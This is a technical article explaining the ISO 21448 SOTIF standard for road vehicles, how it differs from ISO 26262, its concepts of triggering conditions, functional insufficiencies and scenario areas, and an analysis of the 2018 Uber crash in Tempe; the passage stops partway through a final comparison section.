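# Insufficient Specifications and Unknown Unsafe Scenarios in ISO 21448, the Standard for Safety of the Intended Functionality

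## Why ISO 26262 was not enough for cars that sense their surroundings

ISO 21448 is an international standard on the safety of road vehicles whose electronic systems sense the traffic around them and act on it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in June 2022 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Engineers shorten the second half of the title to SOTIF. The standard covers harm that occurs when nothing in the system has broken, such as a car hitting someone while its camera, computer and brakes all work as specified. ISO (2022) traces such harm to "functional insufficiencies", which include gaps in the specification as well as limits of the technology.

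ISO 26262, which is older than ISO 21448, deals with the harm caused when something breaks. Carmakers follow both standards by choice. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that a new vehicle model must meet national and international rules before it goes on sale, but no authority certifies its individual equipment. It adds that firms adopt industrial standards voluntarily, partly for the commercial advantage.

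### How ISO 26262 deals with faults

ISO first published ISO 26262 in 2011 and revised it in December 2018. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the standard adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, to road vehicles. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Nobody can remove all risk from a car, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out, so engineers aim to remove the unreasonable part, which is the risk that society would not accept.

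A fault is an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can make a system deviate from its specification. Some faults come from wear, such as a cracked solder joint or a degraded memory cell. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the IEC 61508 definition of the resulting random hardware failure, which occurs at a random time through degradation of the hardware. Engineers cannot predict when a given joint will crack, but they can estimate a rate for thousands of them. Systematic faults are mistakes in design or manufacture. If a programmer gets a sign wrong, every car with that code goes wrong in the same way on the same input. Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014) defines a systematic failure as one deterministically related to a cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures can eliminate.

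Under ISO 26262, engineers start by asking what harm a vehicle function could do if it malfunctioned. For each hazard they set a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the car must not brake hard without cause". They then rate the hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well a driver could control it. The rating gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D, which determines how rigorous the work to meet the goal must be. For instance, the standard highly recommends independent parallel redundancy in the software architecture at level D, but makes no recommendation for or against it at levels A and B.

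From there the work follows the V-model. Engineers refine each safety goal into more detailed requirements down the left side of the V, then test against those requirements up the right side. The braking goal, for example, might first become a requirement that two independent channels confirm every request to brake. At the next level down, each braking message must carry a checksum, and the receiving unit must discard any message whose checksum is wrong. At the bottom, a programmer writes the few lines of code that discard those messages. Engineers then test that code against the checksum requirement, the assembled software against the two-channel requirement, and finally the whole car against the safety goal.

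### Two assumptions in the V-model

Successful testing shows that a car meets its specification, but ISO 26262 does not address whether the specification itself is safe. In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO states that the older series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and addresses faults that make the system deviate from it. ISO (2011) had already excluded the "nominal performance" of systems, meaning how well they work when free of faults, from the first edition, and gave adaptive cruise control as an example of such a system. ISO kept this wording in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018).

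*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that the left side of the V also assumes that engineers can fully specify every component's behaviour, since otherwise they have nothing to verify the next refinement against. The paper credits this observation to earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues.

The assumption of safety concerns the top of the V-model, and the assumption of completeness concerns its descending side. Either can fail while the other holds. They are easy to confuse, especially because ISO defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality".

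Suppose a maker specifies that an adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car at a distance from the one ahead, must follow at a gap of a third of a second at any speed. The specification is complete on this point, since one number covers every case. It can be broken down into requirements for the radar and the throttle, and the finished car will pass every test. At 108 km/h, however, the car will follow ten metres behind a lorry, which is unsafe, and ISO 26262 does not rule this out.

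Few people would call a function that stops a car for pedestrians in its path unsafe, but specifying it requires a definition of a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone can write one, because human categories like this are hard to define by rules and seem to need examples as well. Engineers can write partial rules. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall lets the software reject some mistaken reports, but it does little to help it recognise a person bent over a pushchair.

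Some of these limits were visible before ISO 26262 came into use. Van Eikema Hommes reviewed a draft of the standard in the summer of 2011. In *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (2012), a presentation from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, she objected that a system can be unsafe even when no component fails, because "the required function may be unsafe". She added that software faults are design errors and that the standard offered no way to identify the design errors that cause hazards. The objection probably mattered little in practice for functions such as airbags and stability control, because the industry already had methods it trusted for checking the design, but it matters much more for a car that must work out what is in front of it.

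### Perception, automation levels and operating conditions

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns raw data from cameras, radar or lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of what is on the road and where. Much of it now relies on machine learning, in which engineers fit software to a large set of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Such software always makes some errors. It may miss a real object, such as a cyclist, which is called a false negative. A false positive is a report of an object that isn't there, such as a vehicle where there is only a road sign.

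How much an error matters depends on who is meant to catch it. ISO takes over a scale of six automation levels from the engineering association SAE:

| Level | What the system does | What the person in the car does | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automated driving | Drives | None to set |
| 1 | Shares the control of steering and speed | Shares that control, watches the road and steps in when needed | Limited |
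| 2 | Controls both steering and speed | Watches the road and steps in when needed | Limited |
| 3 | Also watches the road and responds to it | Stays ready to take over on request | Limited |
| 4 | Also copes by itself when something goes wrong | Has no driving duties | Limited |
| 5 | The same as at Level 4 | Has no driving duties | Unlimited |

The last column refers to the operational design domain, the conditions under which a driving system is specified to work. These conditions can be narrow. Delseny and colleagues cite the first international regulation for a Level 3 system, adopted in June 2020, which allowed automated lane keeping only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

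### A camera facing the low sun

A car whose automatic emergency braking depends on a single forward camera can fail to brake for a pedestrian even when its brakes work perfectly. If the car is driving west on a clear evening with the sun a few degrees above the road, sunlight can saturate part of the image sensor. A pedestrian crossing in that part of the image has almost no contrast, so the detector misses them. The planning software then treats the road as empty and holds the car's speed, and the brakes get no command.

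An engineer who took this car apart afterwards would find no fault. The sensor saturates at the brightness given in its data sheet, and the code runs as written. If the sun had dropped behind a building, the sensor's next frame would have been usable.

The usual analyses probably would not have revealed the problem beforehand either. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail and follow the consequences upward. For the camera, they would list a missing, frozen or corrupted image, but not glare, because a healthy camera pointed at the sun has not failed. Fault tree analysis starts with an unwanted event, such as "car does not brake for pedestrian", and works down through its possible causes. A thoughtful analyst might well add glare to the tree, but nothing in the method prompts this. Van Eikema Hommes complains that the real analysis happens in the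 analyst's head and the tree merely records it. Glare is also hard to express as a failure rate, which describes how hardware wears out, because the frequency of glare depends on the direction of the road, the hour, the season and the weather. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) says that functional safety looks inward at malfunctioning components, and that an automated vehicle also needs an assessment that looks outward.

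The remedies also differ. A second, identical camera protects against a cracked solder joint, since the joints in both cameras are unlikely to crack at the same time. It does not help against low sun, which blinds both cameras at once. A sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar, would help, as would driving more slowly when the image washes out.

The maker could also declare low sun outside the operational design domain. That would not solve the problem, because a car can round a bend and face the sun a second later. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) similarly argues that safety should include an acceptable response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces a vehicle out of its domain.

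### From working group to full standard

The engineers revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 came to believe that a system's limitations could violate a safety goal even when nothing in the vehicle had failed, and a working group formed to address the problem. According to *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*, from the trade publication Automotive IQ, the material was first meant to be Part 14 of ISO 26262, and its scope and complexity delayed the revision. Kurt Shuler of the chip-technology firm Arteris told Yoshida (2019), in *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*, that the decision to publish it separately was a "close vote" and that sceptics questioned whether it was needed at all. Shuler thought the new framework was useful and necessary but not sufficient.

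In January 2019 ISO issued the first version as ISO/PAS 21448, a publicly available specification, which is a provisional document. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) was aimed at emergency braking and similar interventions and at driver assistance of Levels 1 and 2, so it mostly covered cars whose drivers were still supposed to watch the road. Firms could consider it for higher levels, with a warning that they might need additional measures.

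The full standard, published in June 2022, runs to 181 pages and replaced an earlier 54-page version. According to ISO, the main changes are that the scope now includes every level of driving automation, the definitions are reworked to clarify how hazards arise, and a new clause covers the operation phase, after customers start using the function. The clause matters because makers of cars that sense their surroundings cannot expect to have met every relevant situation before they sell them. Work on a second edition has since begun.

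The 2022 standard applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers functions whose safety depends on situational awareness from complex sensors and algorithms. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a Level 2 system steers, and remote operators whose instructions affect the vehicle's decisions. It excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers and cyberattacks, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. It also excludes hazards that a technology causes directly, which that technology's own standards address. For example, IEC 60825 covers eye injuries from lidar beams. Deliberate abuse of a system and established functions such as airbags and stability control are also out of scope.

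### Why functional insufficiencies are not treated as systematic faults

When low sun makes a camera miss a pedestrian, the result looks much like that of a systematic fault. The same glare blinds the same camera every time, and only a design change will stop it. ISO acknowledges in the introduction to ISO 21448 that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. It treats them separately because the measures that address them are specific to ISO 21448 and complement those of ISO 26262.

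The example of the second camera partly supports that reason. But the reason does not make the two kinds of cause different in nature, and changing the specification can move the boundary between them. If the manufacturer had specified that the camera must detect pedestrians with the sun five degrees above the horizon, the same miss would have been a deviation from the specification, and ISO 26262 would have applied to it. The two standards also overlap at the component level. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) places component insufficiencies within the scope of both, but notes that ISO 26262 does not yet cover those of AI components well enough.

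*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the separation makes firms spend effort keeping two sets of activities and documents consistent, and that it leaves a problem in ISO 26262 unsolved. The standard still requires engineers to validate their safety concepts, the plans by which a design is meant to reach its safety goals. The paper could not determine how to do this with the measures ISO 26262 defines when sensors are noisy, as all cameras and radars on the road are.

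## How ISO 21448 explains harm without a fault

ISO 21448 traces harm to something on the road that a working system cannot handle. ISO (2022) gives the example of a car on a highway whose automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes "at X g for Y seconds", with both values left unspecified. The braking endangers the people inside the car and anyone driving close behind.

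### From a road sign to a rear-end collision

The chain of causes starts with a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. A scenario is a sequence of traffic scenes over time, with the actions and events that link them. In this example, the car enters a bend, the sign comes into view, and the car drives past it. ISO describes the triggering condition only as "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification". It could be the sign's size, the low light, a bend that puts the sign straight ahead of the car, or some combination of these. Somebody still has to find out which, and this can be hard when the detector has learned from data.

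The circumstance matters only because it activates a weakness in the system, which ISO calls a functional insufficiency. In the example, the weakness is inaccurate perception or a misclassification by the perception algorithm. A better detector could recognize the same sign correctly in the same light.

An insufficiency in one element of the system, such as the detector, first causes an output insufficiency, meaning inadequate output from that element. Here the detector outputs a false positive, and the planning software responds by commanding the brakes.

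The car then brakes hard on an open road, which is the hazardous behaviour. The term applies to the vehicle as a whole, and many output insufficiencies never lead to hazardous behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* notes that a momentary error is often harmless and that danger usually comes from a pattern of errors over time. A false report that lasts for one camera frame would cause almost no braking. If it persists and the car brakes at 0.7 g for a full second, the car slows by about 25 km/h.

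Unwanted braking is a hazard, but it hurts nobody if the road behind is empty. Harm requires a hazardous event, in which the hazard coincides with conditions that allow it to injure someone. In ISO's highway example from the 2019 version of the standard, another vehicle is following, its driver may be unable to brake in time, and the two collide. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, so a collision that damages only the vehicles does not count.

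The sign and the following vehicle are separate conditions, and the risk depends on how often they occur together. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) notes that the 2022 text requires engineers to account for any statistical dependence between such conditions when they use the second one to argue that the risk is low. If the troublesome signs mostly stand near busy junctions, for example, another vehicle will be close behind the car there more often than elsewhere. Multiplying the two average frequencies would then understate the risk.

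In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and both kinds of insufficiency depend on it. Defining it by its causes or consequences is therefore circular. They propose starting from harm, then defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

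This removes the circularity, but it does not specify how hard a car may brake before the braking becomes hazardous. ISO 21448 allows the manufacturer to decide, because an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that counts as reasonable, may include such physical limits. Someone has to set X and Y, and their values affect which scenarios count as hazardous.

### When one insufficiency is enough

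Whether the detector's mistake leads to braking depends on the rest of the system. If the car brakes on the camera's report alone, the camera has what ISO calls a single-point functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour once something activates it. If a radar must also report an obstacle in the same place before the car brakes, the camera has a multiple-point functional insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behaviour only together with a weakness in another element.

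A large metal sign can still defeat this design because it can look like a vehicle to the camera and give the radar a strong echo.

### Misuse by the people in the car

ISO 21448 also includes misuse in the chain of events that leads to harm. Direct misuse can help cause the hazardous behaviour itself, so the standard counts it as a potential triggering condition. In one of the standard's examples, a driver switches on a highway function in a city, and the car does not react to a stop sign.

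Indirect misuse makes hazardous behaviour harder to control or makes the injuries worse. A passenger who has unbuckled their seat belt is more likely to get hurt when the car brakes for the sign, but does not cause the braking. When indirect misuse contributes to harm, the system typically has two insufficiencies. ISO describes a Level 2 car whose sensing leads it onto a wrong path while its driver-monitoring camera fails to detect that the driver is not paying attention. Each insufficiency has its own triggering condition, and both must occur while the driver is looking away.

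The standard excludes deliberate abuse. The 2021 draft gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel.

### Gaps in the specification and limits of the technology

A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. ISO defines an insufficiency of specification as a "specification, possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. For example, an adaptive cruise control may have an incomplete rule for the distance to the vehicle ahead, so the car does not keep a safe gap. A specification may also leave out an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot process it properly.

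The word "possibly" matters because a complete specification can still be insufficient, like the cruise control rule that fixes the gap at a third of a second. The definition also covers requirements that engineers derive later, such as those from a hazard analysis, even if their company keeps them in a database and does not call them a specification.

A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way. ISO lists limited computing performance, limited sensor range and limited actuation, such as brakes that cannot slow the car quickly enough.

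The uncommon sign and the sign that looks like a vehicle are therefore different problems. Nobody specified what the car should do about the uncommon sign, so the remedy is to add that to the specification. In the braking example, the specification may correctly require the system to brake for vehicles and ignore signs, but the detector is not good enough at telling them apart.

One situation can involve both a performance insufficiency and an insufficient specification. Putze and colleagues describe an automated car behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can hardly observe the load, which is a performance insufficiency, so the car does not increase its distance. If the ice falls, the car performs a badly specified evasive manoeuvre and may swerve into the next lane. The example also shows that hazardous behaviour can be an omission, such as not dropping back.

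The same limitation can sometimes be classified as either a performance insufficiency or an insufficiency of specification, depending on how it is described. ISO lists limited sensor range as the former, whereas *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives a detection range chosen badly for the operational design domain as an example of the latter. Both descriptions could fit a car on a fast road whose sensor detects objects only up to 80 metres ahead. The technology is the limit if no available sensor has a longer range, but the specification is inadequate if the engineers asked for this sensor when a better one was available. ISO 21448 covers the car either way, so the distinction mainly helps engineers choose a remedy.

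### Why every insufficiency starts as a "potential" one

Under both definitions, a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology counts as an insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour, or to a failure to prevent or mitigate foreseeable indirect misuse. Until someone has established that it does, the standard calls it a "potential functional insufficiency". Triggering conditions are likewise called "potential" until someone has established their contribution.

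Engineers therefore cannot compile the list by inspecting components one at a time, because they need to list combinations of a weakness and a condition in a particular car. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) illustrates this with a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curved roads. In one car-following scenario, the system works as intended. In another, with the same radar, a slower vehicle is ahead on a curve, the radar detects it late, and the car brakes too late to avoid hitting it.

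The 2019 version of ISO 21448 suggests searching for these combinations both by starting from the known limits of components and looking for scenarios in which they would matter, and by starting from road conditions and looking for limits they would expose. Both searches start from a limit or condition that someone has already thought of.

Engineers can then test whether a potential triggering condition actually affects a function. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023), they simulate the function with and without a condition such as limited visibility and compare its performance. If the performance differs, the condition is confirmed as a triggering condition, and the tests also show the threshold at which it starts to matter. The paper adds that the number of triggering conditions in the real world is infinite, so nobody can cover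 them all by hand.

A positive result from such a test is good evidence, but a negative result is much weaker because it rules out the condition only in the scenarios the engineers tried. For example, a car might brake for a wet sign on a bend even though neither rain nor a sign on a bend affects the braking system on its own. Twenty candidate conditions give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A list made in advance will therefore probably include many candidates that never cause trouble and omit some that do.

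### The four areas

ISO deals with this by sorting the scenarios themselves, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: engineers have tested the car with a certain sign, and it does not brake | Area 2: engineers have tested the car with a certain sign, and it brakes |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has considered a certain sign, and the car would not brake for it | Area 3: nobody has considered a certain sign, and the car would brake for it |

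In 2019 ISO called the scenarios in Areas 2 and 3 "unsafe". The 2021 draft used "hazardous" in the titles of the clauses on these scenarios, and the 2022 standard kept that word to describe the areas. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, a hazardous scenario in the 2022 text is one that causes hazardous behaviour.

The new word, "hazardous", is better because "unsafe" suggests that the risk is unacceptable. A scenario can be hazardous and still carry an acceptable risk if it is rare enough or the likely injuries are minor enough. In the 2019 version's example of emergency braking, the engineers eliminate every known cause of false braking except a drinks can moving in front of the car. They accept this one because they assume it is very improbable. The scenario stays in Area 2, and the maker releases the car with what the older wording would call a known unsafe scenario.

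People often draw the areas as regions of different sizes, which shrink or grow during development. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the method as reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains. But Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that in the 2022 text, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One scenario in which a vehicle misreads a sign on a busy motorway may matter more than a thousand unusual scenarios on roads that hardly anyone uses.

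Scenarios move between the areas as the work goes on. Analysis or testing can uncover a sign that makes the car brake, which moves the scenario from Area 3 to Area 2. If the engineers then improve the detector so that the car ignores the sign, the scenario moves to Area 1. Testing also moves harmless scenarios from Area 4 to Area 1, although the 2019 version makes no further use of Area 4.

The engineers can also restrict the function, for example by switching off emergency braking where the sensors are unreliable. ISO (2019) counts this as a way to move a scenario into Area 1. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) applies the four areas to scenarios within the operational design domain. On that reading, restricting the domain removes the scenario from the four areas. The sign is still beside the road, and the restriction works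 only if the car can recognise where it applies.

Redesign can also create new hazardous scenarios. If engineers raise the amount of evidence the system needs before it brakes, it may stop reacting to the sign but brake too late for a stationary lorry with a flat, brightly painted rear. ISO (2019) therefore calls for regression tests after a change, to check that functions that worked before still work.

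### Clauses 5 to 13 as a loop

The standard arranges this work in nine clauses, and a bad result at almost any point sends the engineers back to change the design.

Clause 5 covers specification and design. The engineers write down what the emergency braking is for, when it is active, which sensors and software it uses, and which limits they know about. They update this description each time they repeat the loop.

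In Clause 6, developers consider the effects of hazardous behavior but not its causes. For example, if the car braked for no reason, a following vehicle could run into it. If developers could show that such an event would cause no harm, or that people could generally control it, they could end the analysis there. They cannot show either for hard braking on a highway, so they set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of collisions of this kind.

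At this stage ISO 21448 requires only a check of whether severity and controllability are above their lowest class, and it assigns no integrity level like those of ISO 26262. Putze and colleagues regard this as a possible step backwards and find no general justification for it in the standard. Their complaint seems fair, because a hazard that could bruise someone gets the same check as one that could kill several people, and the acceptance criteria have to account for the difference later.

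Clause 7 deals with the causes of hazardous behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* distinguishes it from Clause 6 by sorting the conditions of a scenario according to their effects. Road friction can affect whether hazardous behaviour leads to harm without affecting the camera image, so it is already relevant in Clause 6. The colour of an obstacle affects only the image, so it becomes relevant in Clause 7. For false braking, the engineers list signs, manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans as possible causes, and estimate how the system responds to each.

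Putze and colleagues report that the response must pass two tests. The remaining risk must be lower than the acceptance criteria allow, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. The second test protects people whose high risk would be obscured by an average. The 2019 version gives the example of a particular structure that always makes the emergency braking system brake excessively. The resulting risk might be negligible across a fleet, but someone who drives past the structure on the way to work would face it every day.

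If the response fails either test, the engineers modify the function under Clause 8. They can improve the detector, add a different kind of sensor, restrict the function or hand control to the driver. In ISO's 2019 illustration, they limit how hard or how long the car can brake. False detections can still occur, but the driver behind has a better chance to react. However, the car will also brake less when the obstacle is real. The engineers then take the changed design back to Clause 5.

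Once the analysis gives an acceptable result, Clause 9 requires a verification and validation strategy. The strategy includes validation targets, which are the test results that the manufacturer will accept as evidence that the acceptance criteria are met. ISO's examples include an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

Clause 10 covers known scenarios. Engineers test the sensing, the planning, the actuators and the whole vehicle. To test for false braking, for example, they can put a manhole cover or a drinks can on a test track. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, which engineers can't script in advance. Instead, they drive long distances, vary the conditions at random and draw statistical conclusions from the results, so they have to decide how much driving is enough.

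Clause 12 covers the review of all the evidence and the recommendation about release. In the 2019 version, the recommendation could be acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. Clause 13 covers the time after release. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that before releasing its cars, the maker must define a process for monitoring them in the field, and that a newly discovered hazard or a change in traffic rules can reopen the evaluation.

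Putze and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 uses "shall", the word that marks a requirement, only in the short list of objectives at the start of each clause, and that these objectives are abstract. Clauses 6, 7 and 9 do not require a maker to quantify risk, so one firm could comply with a measured rate of false braking and another with the reasoned judgement of its experts. This leeway matters outside the industry too, because a German regulation on autonomous vehicles accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

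### What counts as a known scenario

ISO's list of definitions has no entry for "known", although much of the scheme depends on the word. The engineers who built the car work for several companies and may not share what they know. For example, a radar supplier may have learned on an earlier project that certain signs give strong echoes, while the carmaker has never heard of the problem. ISO (2019) asks carmakers and suppliers at every tier to cooperate in finding such limits. After release, a few drivers may know exactly where the car brakes for no reason long before the manufacturer does.

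It is also unclear what these people must know. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for producing test scenarios, counts a scenario as known if it comes from real-world observations or an existing database, or if experts designed it. By this rule, engineers can know a scenario without knowing what their car will do in it. ISO (2019), by contrast, moves a hazardous scenario from Area 3 to Area 2 when someone detects it, which suggests that people must also know about the hazard.

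The two readings differ when a sign in a public database would make this car brake, but nobody has tried the sign on the car. The review's rule puts the scenario in Area 2, while ISO's wording seems to leave it in Area 3. The second reading is safer, because a maker who treats the database as knowledge might think the search is finished before anyone has run the tests. The final title of Clause 10 also fits this reading. The title was "Evaluation of known hazardous scenarios" in the 2021 draft, and ISO removed "hazardous" in 2022. Engineers often have to evaluate a known scenario to find out whether it is hazardous.

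Knowledge about a system can also become outdated. ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle". When a maker changes the detector's software, its earlier test results describe the old version, and some scenarios may no longer belong in Area 1. A road authority can have the same effect by introducing a new sign design, even if the car stays the same.

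Whether a scenario is known can depend on how specifically it is described. A logical scenario gives a range for quantities such as speed and distance, while a concrete scenario fixes a value for each. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* observes that a search can start from a known logical scenario and find an unknown concrete one.

Suppose a maker's catalogue includes the scenario "car passes a road sign on the outside of a bend at highway speed". The detector mistakes a certain large sign for a stationary vehicle on every bend, and the system brakes for any vehicle straight ahead and no more than two seconds away. The sign stands four metres outside the car's path, and the car travels at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second.

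On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the sign is straight ahead when the car is about 90 metres, or three seconds, away from it. By the time the car is two seconds away, the sign is more than two metres to the side, and the car does not brake. On a bend with a radius of 400 metres, the sign is straight ahead at about 57 metres, or 1.9 seconds, and the car brakes. If the engineers had tested only the gentler bend, they would have catalogued the scenario as known and not hazardous.

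## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe as a gap in the specification

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was jaywalking (crossing away from a crosswalk). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

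The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from Uber's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that contributed to the crash. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without such failures, so the case shows how well the standard's terms fit a real accident.

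### The last six seconds

The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
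| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from the object's goal and tracking history (its earlier positions). The goal depended on how the software classified the object. For example, it generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its tracking history.

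The software could detect the woman's movement across the road only from the sequence of her positions, which it discarded each time it reclassified her. When a classification lasted long enough for a new sequence to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. Classifying her correctly would have helped only partly, because the software did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from her observed velocity, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

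At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. Uber defined any such situation as an emergency, in which the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act. The system did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told investigators it had been concerned about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres.

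After the second was up, the car could brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Braking within the limits could no longer prevent this one, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

The rule against braking to make a crash less severe probably mattered more than the delay. If braking had built up at the permitted rate, it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 0.7 g, and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. But Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on this road. With that deceleration, it would have stopped from 69 km/h in about 21 metres, and it was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed than the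 actual 63 km/h.

The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

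The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

### The crash in the terms of ISO 21448

Any analysis of the crash under ISO 21448 is retrospective, because ISO issued its first document on SOTIF in January 2019, ten months after the crash. That document was not written mainly for Level 4 systems, which is how the NTSB describes Uber's intended design, and even the 2022 standard does not cover development vehicles.

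The clearest insufficiency of specification is the lack of any provision for jaywalkers, which resembles ISO's example of the uncommon road sign. The pedestrian's crossing was at least part of the triggering condition. The hazardous behaviour was an omission, since the car did not brake for her.

The rule that discarded the tracking history was also an insufficiency of specification, but of a different sort, because the rule was complete and unambiguous and the software followed it. ISO 21448 includes insufficient specifications of individual elements as well as of the whole vehicle function, so a rule inside the path predictor qualifies.

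The changing classifications look like a performance insufficiency, and each wrong label looks like an output insufficiency of the perception software. The changing classifications and the software's discarding of the tracking history would each have done less harm without the other, so both look like multiple-point insufficiencies.

The investigators gave two explanations for the wrong labels. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the factual reports behind the final one, says that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The final report repeats this, but its analysis attributes the error to the difficulty of identifying objects, a challenge for any such system. The wrong labels were a further consequence of the specification if the location prevented the right classification, but a limit of the technology if the classifier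 could not recognise a person behind a bicycle.

The restricted braking belongs with the specification because Uber chose the limit, and the brakes were capable of more than 0.7 g. It is therefore not a case of "limited actuation", one of ISO's examples of a performance insufficiency. Arguably, Uber chose the limit because its perception produced false alarms, which is a performance insufficiency. If so, a measure against one insufficiency created another. Uber removed the suppression after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

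The operator's use of her phone fits indirect misuse, because it made the car's hazardous behaviour harder to control but did not cause it. The car had a second insufficiency, as it filmed the operator but could not detect that she was distracted. Uber later installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. Classifying the phone use as misuse is still debatable, because the operator was Uber's employee rather than a customer. She was its main safeguard in emergencies, so her inattention was also the failure of a safety measure.

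The woman's crossing is harder to call misuse, because ISO defines misuse as usage in a way that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend, and she was not using the car. However, ISO's overview of hazards also lists foreseeable misuse "by other road participants", and she was breaking Arizona law.

### What each standard would have caught

An ISO 26262 analysis would probably have identified the hazard but missed these causes. Any competent team would have listed "the car does not brake for a person in its path" as a hazard, then looked for faults that could produce it, such as a failed radar or a lost message to the brakes. The code that discarded the tracking history did what its designers had specified, so it was not a fault.

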